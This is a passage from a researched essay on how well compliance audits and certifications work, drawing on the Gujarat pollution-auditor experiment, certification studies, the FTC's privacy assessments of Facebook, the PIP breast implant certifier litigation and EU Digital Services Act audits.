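Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as you would expect if the auditors had started from the result the plant wanted.

Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly when the researchers assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

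Emissions from plants in the treatment group also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the control group, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This is a modest effect across the whole group, but it is still impressive because the researchers changed only the auditing and left the pollution limits alone.

The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if the auditors had known nobody would repeat their measurements.

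### What SOC 2 and ISO audits could adopt

| Change | How it could work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A scheme draws an auditor from a panel with the right expertise | Clients can choose another scheme, and a new auditor has to learn the system |
| Central payment | Clients pay into a fund, which pays the auditor | Somebody has to run the fund, and fixed fees could break competition law |
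| Back-checks | A second auditor repeats a few tests on a random sample of clients | Clients have to consent and somebody has to pay |
| Pay for accuracy | Auditors earn more when back-checks confirm their results | Many findings are judgments with no measurement to compare them with |

Random assignment and central payment would be the hardest to introduce. Gujarat's plants had to accept the new auditors because the regulator required audits and supported the experiment. SOC 2 is voluntary, and a company could get an ISO certificate instead if the AICPA took away its choice of accountant. A government that makes audits compulsory could impose both changes, which is relevant to proposals for a public body to oversee AI auditors. A group of large customers, such as banks, might also do so by accepting only reports from auditors they had assigned.

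Back-checks are the most promising change because they work even if the client keeps choosing the auditor. They also suit computer records. If an accountant reported that Pellworth closed 25 leavers' accounts on time, a second accountant could get those records from Pellworth's own systems a month later and compare the times. The second accountant should not use the compliance platform's copy, which may be the source of any error.

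Back-checks need not be expensive. If repeating ten tests costs $6,000 and one report in 20 gets a back-check, the average cost is $300 per report, or 1% of Pellworth's audit fee. A firm that signs 250 reports a year could expect about a dozen back-checks, which would make wholesale copying very risky.

Accreditation bodies already have authority over the ISO certifiers they accredit, so they could revisit some clients after the certifier has left. For SOC 2, back-checks would fit best in the SOC Quality Center, which the AICPA is considering as a mark of quality for participating firms, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Firms could join only if they agreed to back-checks and wrote the necessary consent into their contracts. The worst firms would stay out, but customers could insist on a report from a member.

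The AICPA or the state boards could also require firms to file every signed SOC 2 report in a confidential registry. DeepDelver found the repeated sentences with a simple text search, and the registry's operator could run the same search on thousands of reports. Companies would worry about putting so many descriptions of their security in one place, so the registry might have to keep only the auditor's tests and results.

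Better auditing might do less for security than it did for pollution in Gujarat. Auditors there reported to a regulator that could order a plant to close, and the worst polluters had the most to fear from honest reporting. Exceptions in a SOC 2 report go to customers, who may ask for an explanation, switch vendors or never read the report.

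## Whether certified organizations are safer

If companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate had half as many data breaches as companies without one, certification might have made them more secure, or careful companies might have been more likely to apply. Statisticians call the second explanation a selection effect. Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is, if the companies that most want a certificate are those with security problems to hide.

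It helps to ask three separate questions:

- Are certified organizations safer than others?
- Does getting certified make an organization safer?
- Does certification make rare, severe failures less likely?

A certificate that careful companies tend to have can help a customer choose a supplier, even if the audit changed nothing. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs evidence that certification makes organizations safer, because the requirement would apply to careless companies too.

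For workplace injuries, there is good evidence that certified sites are safer on average and that certification is part of the reason. The evidence for information security is much weaker, and for rare disasters there is almost none in any field.

### How researchers deal with selection

Imagine that some warehouses get certified to a safety standard and others do not. Their injuries per 100 workers might look like this:

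| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified warehouses | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| All uncertified warehouses | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Uncertified warehouses that started out similar to the certified ones | 5 | 4 | −1 |

In the year after certification, the certified warehouses have four fewer injuries per 100 workers than the uncertified ones, but they already had three fewer before they applied. Their rate fell by two, and part of that drop may be due to something that affected every warehouse, such as safer forklifts. Injuries also fell by one per 100 workers at the similar warehouses without a certificate, so the best estimate is that certification prevented one injury per 100 workers.

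Matching means finding a comparison group similar to the certified organizations. Researchers often estimate each organization's propensity score, which is the probability that it would get certified given its size, industry and past record, and compare organizations with similar scores. Difference-in-differences means subtracting the comparison group's change from the certified group's change.

These methods can still mislead if something else changes when an organization gets certified. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace worn-out ladders. Researchers would then credit the certificate for a drop in injuries that the new ladders caused. Matching does not solve this problem, because a manager's attitude to safety rarely appears in the data.

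### Workplace injuries

The best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that formed the basis for ISO 45001. It required organizations to have certain processes and procedures, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does, and did not set a maximum injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification data for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces.

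One study found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The researchers also used matching and difference-in-differences to estimate that certification reduced the number of cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker was transferred to another job or given restricted duties by 24%. The 20% reduction is large for a standard that lets employers set their own targets.

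In this study, as in others of its kind, a change of management could explain both the certificate and the improvement. Employers also keep the injury records. After certification, they might record more minor injuries than before, which would hide part of the benefit, or they might feel pressure to record fewer. The 20% is an average, so a buyer cannot conclude that a particular certified factory is safe. "Encouraging" would be a fairer description of the result than "astonishing", the word the certifier BSI uses. A comparison of six companies in Iran found no clear effect, but the sample is too small to settle much.

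Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. Safety improved more than expected after certification, and so did sales growth, labor productivity and profitability. Certification may have caused all of these improvements, but because they happened together, the companies may also have been improving anyway and applied for certification along the way.

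ISO 9001 is a useful check because it covers quality, not safety. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, analyzed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Those that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Some of this gap may reflect selection that matching missed, since managers know more about their company's prospects than researchers do, and those who expect to close next year are unlikely to pay for a new quality system.

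In the 2008 version of the paper, Levine and Toffel report that injury rates fell slightly at adopters but total injury costs did not. This result is much weaker than the one for OHSAS 18001. The difference suggests that a management system helps mainly with what the organization sets out to manage, so a certificate for one kind of risk is poor evidence about another.

### A privacy seal that picked out worse websites

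In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and the sites displayed its seal to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular ones. He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

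Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among sites without it.

The underlying logic applies to any certificate. By Bayes' rule, learning that an organization is certified should raise your confidence in it only if

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy organizations are more likely to be certified than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. It does not matter that most certified sites were fine. Most uncertified sites were fine too.

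Edelman attributes the result to lax certification. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and the sites paid its fees. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change its practices or privacy statement. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006 (a figure that includes less popular sites). This trend is less certain than the main result because Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behavior.

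TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. This is compatible with Edelman's numbers, because Edelman tested whether the seal identified better sites, not whether certification improved them. A site that cuts its junk email from 400 messages a week to 200 has improved but can still be worse than most sites.

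A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not prohibit, such as sending a lot of email. Edelman, who disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practices. This defense is reasonable because customers read SOC logos in much the same way.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy. That rate was lower than among uncertified sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, certified sites were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy. Three bad sites are too few to support a conclusion. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed the program to new ones, so its thoroughness may have been hard to sustain.

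OHSAS 18001 probably attracted better organizations than TRUSTe because it was harder for a bad organization to get. A dangerous factory had to change a lot before an on-site audit, whereas a dishonest website operator could get TRUSTe's seal by filling in a form. ISO/IEC 27001 is also hard to get. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) reports that certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. A company with good security has less to fix, so it pays less. Ready-made policies and invented evidence would remove this difference by letting a careless company get certified in a week, and the certificate would then no longer indicate that a company is careful about security.

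### Information security

No published study appears to have tested whether companies with SOC 2 reports suffer fewer breaches. Such a study would be difficult because the reports are confidential, and researchers often cannot tell which companies have one, let alone what it covers.

*Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) used hand-collected data and found that 29% of S&P 500 companies had some kind of SOC audit. Companies that depended more on technology were more likely to have one. The audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees per company. These findings do not show whether security improved after the audits.

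In a summary of the study, Schoenfeld argues that if managers are rational, the benefits of a SOC audit must be at least as large as the fee. These benefits go to the company and need not include better security. A cloud provider that wins a $5 million contract because it has a SOC 2 report has spent its money well even if its security is unchanged. In an earlier paper, *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (2020), Schoenfeld cautions that SOC audits "do not guarantee against data breaches".

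Researchers have studied ISO/IEC 27001 more, but mostly by looking at share prices and profits. Özmen and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Two studies, of 32 and 25 companies, found no benefit to share prices. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found a positive reaction to 111 announcements, and another study of 143 American companies linked certification to higher profitability. A rising share price shows that investors expect the certificate to benefit the company, but they may expect more sales rather than fewer breaches, and they know little more about the company's security than its customers do.

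Özmen and colleagues also repeat a claim that certified organizations had fewer security breaches. The claim comes from a German survey by Mirtsch (2023), *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, but the survey's figures do not support it. Of the 53 organizations that had adopted the standard, 16 (30%) reported an incident, compared with 28 (22%) of the other 127. Only 20 of the 53 adopters were certified, and the survey does not give their incidents separately.

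These figures do not show that the standard causes breaches, either. Adopters may have been bigger targets, or better at noticing incidents. More than a third of adopters either didn't know whether they had had an incident or didn't answer. The survey therefore cannot establish whether certification makes organizations safer.

The most informative research on audits and breaches concerns financial audits rather than SOC 2 examinations. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) studies the financial audits that listed American companies must have, which test some of the same controls as SOC 2 examinations, such as who can get into a system. The auditors' regulator, the PCAOB, first inspected different accounting firms in different years, so Liu could compare clients of firms the PCAOB had inspected with clients of firms it had not yet inspected.

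Clients of the inspected firms were about 20% less likely to have a breach. However, if inspections had no effect, a result this strong could still turn up by chance almost one time in ten. The effect also came mainly from small accounting firms, and breaches started falling a year before the inspections, which is hard to explain if the inspections were the cause. (Liu suggests that companies may have tightened their controls in anticipation.)

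Liu also looked at accounting firms that had a client suffer a breach. The firms' other clients, in other states, became about 40% less likely to be breached, although the drop took at least two years to appear. When Liu allowed for changing conditions within each state, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect. *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that auditors learn from breaches. It reports interview evidence that auditors who have been through a breach at one client pay more attention to cyber risk at others.

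This evidence and the Gujarat experiment make it plausible that better auditing improves how companies behave, but they do not show that SOC 2 and ISO audits, as auditors usually perform them, are good enough to do so.

### Certificates without change

An organization can adopt a standard on paper without changing its practices. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, and it is close to what Power called decoupling. The certificate looks the same either way, so average results are hard to apply to a particular supplier. If half of all certified factories took OHSAS 18001 seriously and cut injuries by 40% while the other half changed nothing, the average reduction would be 20%.

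Aravind and Christmann found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, the quality of implementation mattered for environmental performance. Frondel, Krätschell and Zwick, in *Environmental Management Systems*, use a survey of more than 4,000 manufacturing facilities to separate adopting a management system from certifying it. They note existing evidence that both steps can reduce environmental harm, but their own estimates are about business performance.

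Mirtsch made the same comparison for information security by asking adopters to rate various benefits from 1 to 5:

| Benefit | Certified adopters | Uncertified adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Better reputation | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Higher sales | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Lower risk of breaches | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Better information security | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The differences are statistically significant for reputation and sales but not for security. The certificate therefore seems to have brought commercial benefits on top of whatever the management system did for security. This evidence is only suggestive, because about 15 certified and 25 uncertified organizations answered, and they rated themselves. But it is consistent with how many companies describe certification, as something their sales department needs.

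A customer who wants to know whether a supplier's adoption is symbolic can ask what the supplier changed because of its last two audits. A company that takes the standard seriously will have examples, such as shutting down a forgotten server. A company that cannot name any changes either had excellent security already or has done little beyond getting the certificate.

### Schemes that prescribe controls

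Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government, prescribes basic controls rather than letting organizations set their own limits. The controls cover firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For instance, an organization must install critical updates within 14 days, however much risk it is prepared to accept. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organization's answers to a questionnaire, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests.

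Prescribed controls make a certificate easier to interpret and to study. All holders of Cyber Essentials had to meet the same update deadline, whereas some holders of ISO/IEC 27001 may allow two weeks to install updates and others three months. A study of ISO/IEC 27001 that found no average effect might be combining companies with strict deadlines, which benefited, and companies with loose ones, which did not.

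Israeli data suggest that companies that adopt more security controls of this kind are less likely to suffer a breach, even after accounting for how attractive a target each company is. But companies can adopt the same controls without being certified, so this is stronger evidence for the controls than for certification.

The British government promotes Cyber Essentials by saying that organizations with its controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This does not show that the controls stop 92% of attacks, because organizations that apply for the certificate may have been more careful to begin with. Small organizations can also receive insurance automatically with certification, so the certified group may include many that face few attacks or forget that they have a policy. A fair test would match certified policyholders with uncertified ones of the same size, industry and coverage,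 and compare how claims changed in both groups after the first group was certified. Insurers have the data for this comparison, and the results would be well worth publishing.

Prescribing a rule does not ensure that an organization follows it. A 14-day patching deadline would have made it easier for an auditor to identify Equifax's 66-day delay as a violation, but someone would still have had to find the unpatched portal.

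No published study appears to have directly compared breaches under Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001. In principle, a fixed list of controls like that in Cyber Essentials should work best against common attacks that exploit well-known weaknesses, because experts largely agree on how to stop them. It should be less effective where threats are new or differ a lot between organizations.

### Rare, severe failures

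Researchers can measure the effect of a safety standard on injuries because injuries are common, but breaches are much rarer. In Liu's data, companies had a breach in only about 1.2% of company-years. If certification reduced this by a fifth, to 0.96%, a simple comparison would need about 29,000 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

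For a disaster that strikes a company once in 1,000 years, the same comparison would need about 350,000 company-years in each group. With ten certified AI developers, that would take 35,000 years. So if certified organizations have had no disasters, that is almost no evidence that certification prevents them, and a single disaster would not prove certification useless.

A good record on small accidents does not reliably indicate a low risk of major ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistakenly treated falling injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were controlling the risk of major accidents. A refinery can prevent most falls with handrails and good boots while neglecting the instruments that warn of an overfilled tower. Similarly, a company might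 get much better at recovering stolen laptops without becoming any harder for a skilled attacker to break into.

The closest evidence on this problem is Lo and colleagues' finding that the benefits of OHSAS 18001 were larger at manufacturers whose operations were complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that trouble at one step spreads quickly to the next. In such operations, a small fault can turn into a disaster. But the study measured companies' ordinary performance, so it gives a reason to investigate severe accidents but doesn't estimate how many certification prevents.

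Researchers could make more progress by studying events that precede disasters, such as alarms that fail to sound or penetration tests in which testers reach a sensitive database, because these happen often enough to count. If certified and uncertified organizations recorded them in the same way, a few years of data could show whether certification makes them less frequent. The results would be most useful for failures whose warning signs people already know.

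## When the law relied on such audits: Facebook, breast implants and online platforms

A customer who distrusts a SOC 2 report can buy from another supplier. When a regulator uses a private audit to check whether a company obeys the law, the people the law protects usually have no such choice, and most never hear of the audit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on accountants to check Facebook's privacy program, and European law relied on private certifiers to check the makers of breast implants. The EU now requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor every year.

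### Facebook writes the controls

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could restrict who saw their information while letting outside app developers collect it. Under the settlement, which became final in 2012, Facebook had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent assessor report on it every two years for 20 years. The law professor Chris Hoofnagle explains in the abstract that opens Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments* that regulators monitor dominant companies instead of fining them because these companies are so rich that ordinary fines do not matter to them.

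Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined the program. Facebook's management had written the assertions, and PwC used them as its criteria. In 2013, 2015 and 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy.

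The third of these reports covered February 2015 to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on users through an outside developer's quiz app, which also collected data on their friends. EPIC, a privacy group that sued to obtain the assessments, says the collection ran from 2014 through 2016 and affected up to 87 million people. Facebook executives knew of the misuse by December 2015, according to CBS News.

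It is unclear whether they told PwC. The public version of the report has 54 pages, and the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reported that more than half of them were fully blacked out. If Facebook didn't tell PwC about this incident, PwC may have had no way of learning about it. But PwC had already noticed the underlying weakness, that Facebook did little to check what outsiders did with its data.

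### A finding that disappeared

Facebook required makers of phones and other devices to go through a certification process before it gave them special access to profile data. For its 2013 report, PwC tested this arrangement with Microsoft and BlackBerry's manufacturer and found "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether the companies followed its data policies. Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) takes this finding from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden. PwC also warned that without proper monitoring, apps that applied users' privacy settings wrongly would be harder to detect.

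The auditing was good but had almost no effect. PwC treated the problem as an exception and still gave a favorable opinion. TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data* points out that the FTC omitted the exception from the version of the report it released to the public.

Facebook then changed the control from checking whether device makers complied with its policy to requiring them to agree to it. PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and listed no exceptions, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). Pellworth would be making a similar change if, after failing to close former employees' accounts on time, it replaced the requirement to close them with a promise from employees not to log in after they leave.

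Anyone who only counted exceptions would have concluded that Facebook had fixed the problem. The FTC, unlike the public, had the full reports and could have compared the control's wording from one to the next. It did ask about other matters. In 2015 and 2017, its staff asked Facebook in writing how the assessments dealt with companies that Facebook had bought. PwC answered the first time that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently, because the 2012 order required a privacy program only for Facebook itself. PwC did test Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them.

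### What the critics got right

In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the redacted reports on Facebook and Google and concluded that the assessments were probably a form of SOC 2 examination. She calls the approach circular because the assessor certifies the privacy program on the basis of management's own assertion that the program is reasonable.

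Google's assessment had seven criteria, including that Google had a written privacy program and employees working on it. Hoofnagle, whom Gray quotes, wondered how 22 pages could cover everything Google did with personal information. PwC gave Google a favorable opinion in 2012. The FTC sued the company that same year for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, a practice the agency had learned about from *The Wall Street Journal*.

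Gray borrows a security expert's comparison of ISO/IEC 27001 certification to a high jump. The company designs its own bar, documents how high it is, and jumps over it, and the certifier confirms the jump. The expert said he would trust the company more if it published the height of the bar.

Gray goes too far in saying that attestation relies on "conclusory hearsay". An accountant has to test management's assertion, and PwC found the gap in Facebook's monitoring because it asked for evidence and got very little. Her criticism of the choice of criteria is more persuasive. The AICPA had published detailed privacy criteria that an accountant could have used for both companies, but Facebook and Google used their own lists. Gray found no sign in the public versions that either company had mapped where personal data went after collection. Without such a map, an assessor would struggle to find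 a leak that management had overlooked.

The accountants' own standard, ISAE 3000, offered the FTC a way to object. Under it, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its intended readers, and those readers should ideally acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. The FTC was the main intended reader, so it could have insisted on seeing and approving the nine assertions before PwC started work.

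An unhelpful audit can also do harm if it protects the company from legal action. When the FTC brought a case against the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, one commissioner dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an outside assessor had approved it. Gray wants the FTC to state clearly that an assessment is not a safe harbor. This matters most where the company chose the criteria, because those criteria could otherwise become part of its legal defense.

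PwC's next assessment went very differently, though the rules had not changed. It covered the two years to February 2019, when Congress, the press and the FTC were looking into Facebook. PwC could not complete the work, but wrote that if it had, it would have found that the privacy controls "were not operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Among other things, Facebook had no properly designed control for handling incidents of data misuse by outsiders. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder, or knew better where to look, once the scandal was public, than that Facebook's controls had got worse since 2017.

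### The 2019 order

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to accept a much stricter order, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) addresses most of the weaknesses in the earlier assessments:

| Weakness in the earlier assessments | Change in the 2019 order |
|---|---|
| Facebook wrote the criteria and could replace a control that failed | The order lists minimum safeguards, including monitoring of outside developers and a test of their compliance at least once a year |
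| Findings could rest on management's word | No finding may rely "primarily" on management's assertions, and the assessor must sign a statement to that effect |
| Readers could not tell what PwC had done | The assessor must identify the documents, samples and interviews behind its findings and explain why they are sufficient |
| Facebook may not have told PwC about Cambridge Analytica | Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, and must report any confirmed misuse by outsiders of 500 or more users' data to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days |
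| Independently run affiliates were out of scope | The privacy program and the assessments must cover WhatsApp |
| Management dealt with the assessor | A committee of independent directors approves the assessor, meets it without management present, and must agree before Facebook can remove it |

Of these changes, the limit on relying on management's word would be the easiest for other audit schemes to copy. The assessor can still ask questions, but if a manager says that Facebook cuts off developers who break the rules, the assessor has to check whether some developers who broke them still have access. The word "primarily" leaves room for argument, but because the assessor must list the evidence, the FTC can see how the assessor interpreted it. The FTC can also demand the assessor's documents, and the assessor may not withhold them as confidential or privileged.

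Facebook still selects the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and still decides how much privacy risk is acceptable. Before launching a product that poses a material risk to privacy, it must write down the risks, the safeguards, and any known safeguards that it decided against, with its reasons. The order does not specify when those reasons would be inadequate. Privacy groups complained at the time that the settlement would produce a "paper trail" and leave Facebook's business model unchanged.

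The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering October 2020 to April 2021. Its report was 230 pages long, though MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found the public version heavily redacted. Protiviti found that the main elements of a privacy program were in place, but identified gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work". In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's chief privacy officer, Protti (2021), wrote that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy.

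Protiviti's findings differed from those in PwC's reports partly because Protiviti was assessing a program only six months old and the order told it to look for gaps. But this time the regulator used the assessor's findings. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* drew on them to argue that Facebook, by then called Meta, had failed to set up an effective program. The problems included weak oversight of outside developers, which had led to the previous case.

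The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Meta called the proposals baseless and said it had spent "vast resources" on the program.

The proposed pause would give an audit real consequences, but it would also put the assessor under heavy pressure. One unfavorable finding could hold up every product at a company that earns billions of dollars a month and would be paying the assessor's fees. A regulator that gives an auditor this much power should probably also choose the auditor, or at least arrange back-checks.

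### Breast implants and the missing gel

Breast implant makers had less freedom than Facebook, because European law set the safety requirements and they had to specify their materials in advance. A certifier still failed to detect a fraud that lasted more than seven years.

Under the EU's medical devices directive, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) could sell its breast implants after a private certifier, known as a notified body, had approved its quality system and, from 2004, examined their design. PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which first approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. The design file named a medical silicone gel made by NuSil. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many implants with an industrial silicone that nobody had approved for that use. Criminal investigators dated the start of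 the fraud to October 2002.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the directive required of a certifier. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually called *Schmitt*, recounts that TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. According to the German court, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Schmitt argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

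TÜV Rheinland maintained that it only had to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). Management-system auditors usually take this position, and the directive partly supported it. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records.

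But the CJEU limited the certifier's discretion. It ruled that a notified body must act "with all due diligence", stay alert, and take all the steps necessary to find out whether a device complies if evidence suggests that it may not. The judgment left compensation largely to national law. The law firm Bristows notes that the directive itself did not make certifiers directly liable to patients without restriction.

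Under the ruling, a certifier has to examine a company's records only if it has evidence of a problem, but that evidence may be in the records. A certifier that looks at very little would therefore rarely have a duty to look further.

### How the French courts resolved it

French courts had a fuller account of the audits because criminal investigators had interviewed TÜV Rheinland's auditors. The auditors said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and that they had looked at PIP's purchasing department. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, they could have seen there that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. That year, PIP made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain this gel.

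If each implant held about 300 grams, PIP would have needed roughly six tonnes of gel that year. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that should have prompted an unannounced visit.

TÜV Rheinland told the court that its auditors could not have been expected to notice, because PIP bought many raw materials for many products. To compare purchases with production, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it each implant needed, and allow for existing stocks and canceled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that such a check would make sense only if there were already grounds for suspicion, and that there were none. It pointed out that until late 2009 the implants had ruptured about as often as other makers'.

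These would be good arguments if PIP's purchases had been 10% too low, but the company had bought none of its main ingredient for a year, which an auditor could notice without a precise calculation. If PIP was using up old stock, the auditor could have asked to see the barrels.

TÜV Rheinland was also a victim of the fraud. French courts convicted two PIP managers and two employees of defrauding the certifier, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). TÜV Rheinland has called the fraud "undetectable". If PIP had forged invoices for gel it never bought, a check of its accounts might have missed the fraud, but a chemical test of an implant could still have exposed it.

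The litigation took more than a decade. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in 2018. In 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages, starting with €3,000 for each plaintiff. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that more than 13,000 women stood to benefit.

In 2023, the Cour de cassation agreed that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties, but it overturned part of the Aix-en-Provence decision because a certifier cannot be responsible for harm that occurred before it could have discovered the problem. The appeals court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud started, although it had also found that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch at their visit in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses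 mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the court had definitively confirmed the certifier's responsibility, while TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* emphasized that the court had quashed all or part of the appeal judgments. A further ruling in January 2024 also accepted that the certifier could be liable, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

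The EU meanwhile replaced its rules with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials a company made or bought match the number of finished devices, the comparison that would have exposed PIP. Surprise visits can still be five years apart, but a manufacturer can no longer be sure of having time to hide materials before an audit.

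The same kind of comparison, between a record the company prepared for the auditor and one it produced for another reason, such as paying a supplier, is useful in other audits. If Pellworth reported that it had reviewed access for 400 accounts, the auditor could check how many user licenses it was paying for. To deceive the auditor, a company then has to keep both sets of records consistent, and most of the people who keep the second set do not know that it matters to the audit.

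### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

The platform chooses its auditor, but it cannot choose a firm that sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or that has already audited it for ten years in a row. The fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and then publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. Citizens therefore learn much more from these reports than Facebook's users learned from PwC's redacted reports, or patients with PIP implants from TÜV Rheinland's certificates.

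Some of the duties are easy to audit. A platform must publish its number of users at least every six months, and it must keep each advertisement in a public archive until a year after it last appeared. An auditor can check both by comparing dates. Other duties are much vaguer. Platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way. They must also assess whether their services pose "systemic risks", for example to elections or to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.

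A vague duty has to be made specific before it can be audited, and the platform does this first. Under audit rules the European Commission adopted in October 2023, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. For example, it might interpret "timely" as deciding 95% of reports within seven days. The auditor must then reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each duty.

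A platform can set its own benchmarks, but the auditor may comment on them publicly. Under the Commission's rules, such comments are one reason for a conclusion of "positive with comments". For example, an auditor could accept that a platform met its seven-day target and add that seven days is too long for a threat of violence. The comment does not oblige the platform to change its target, but the platform must respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations and justify any that it rejects. A SOC 2 report, by contrast, normally has no place for the accountant to write that a commitment was acceptable but weak.

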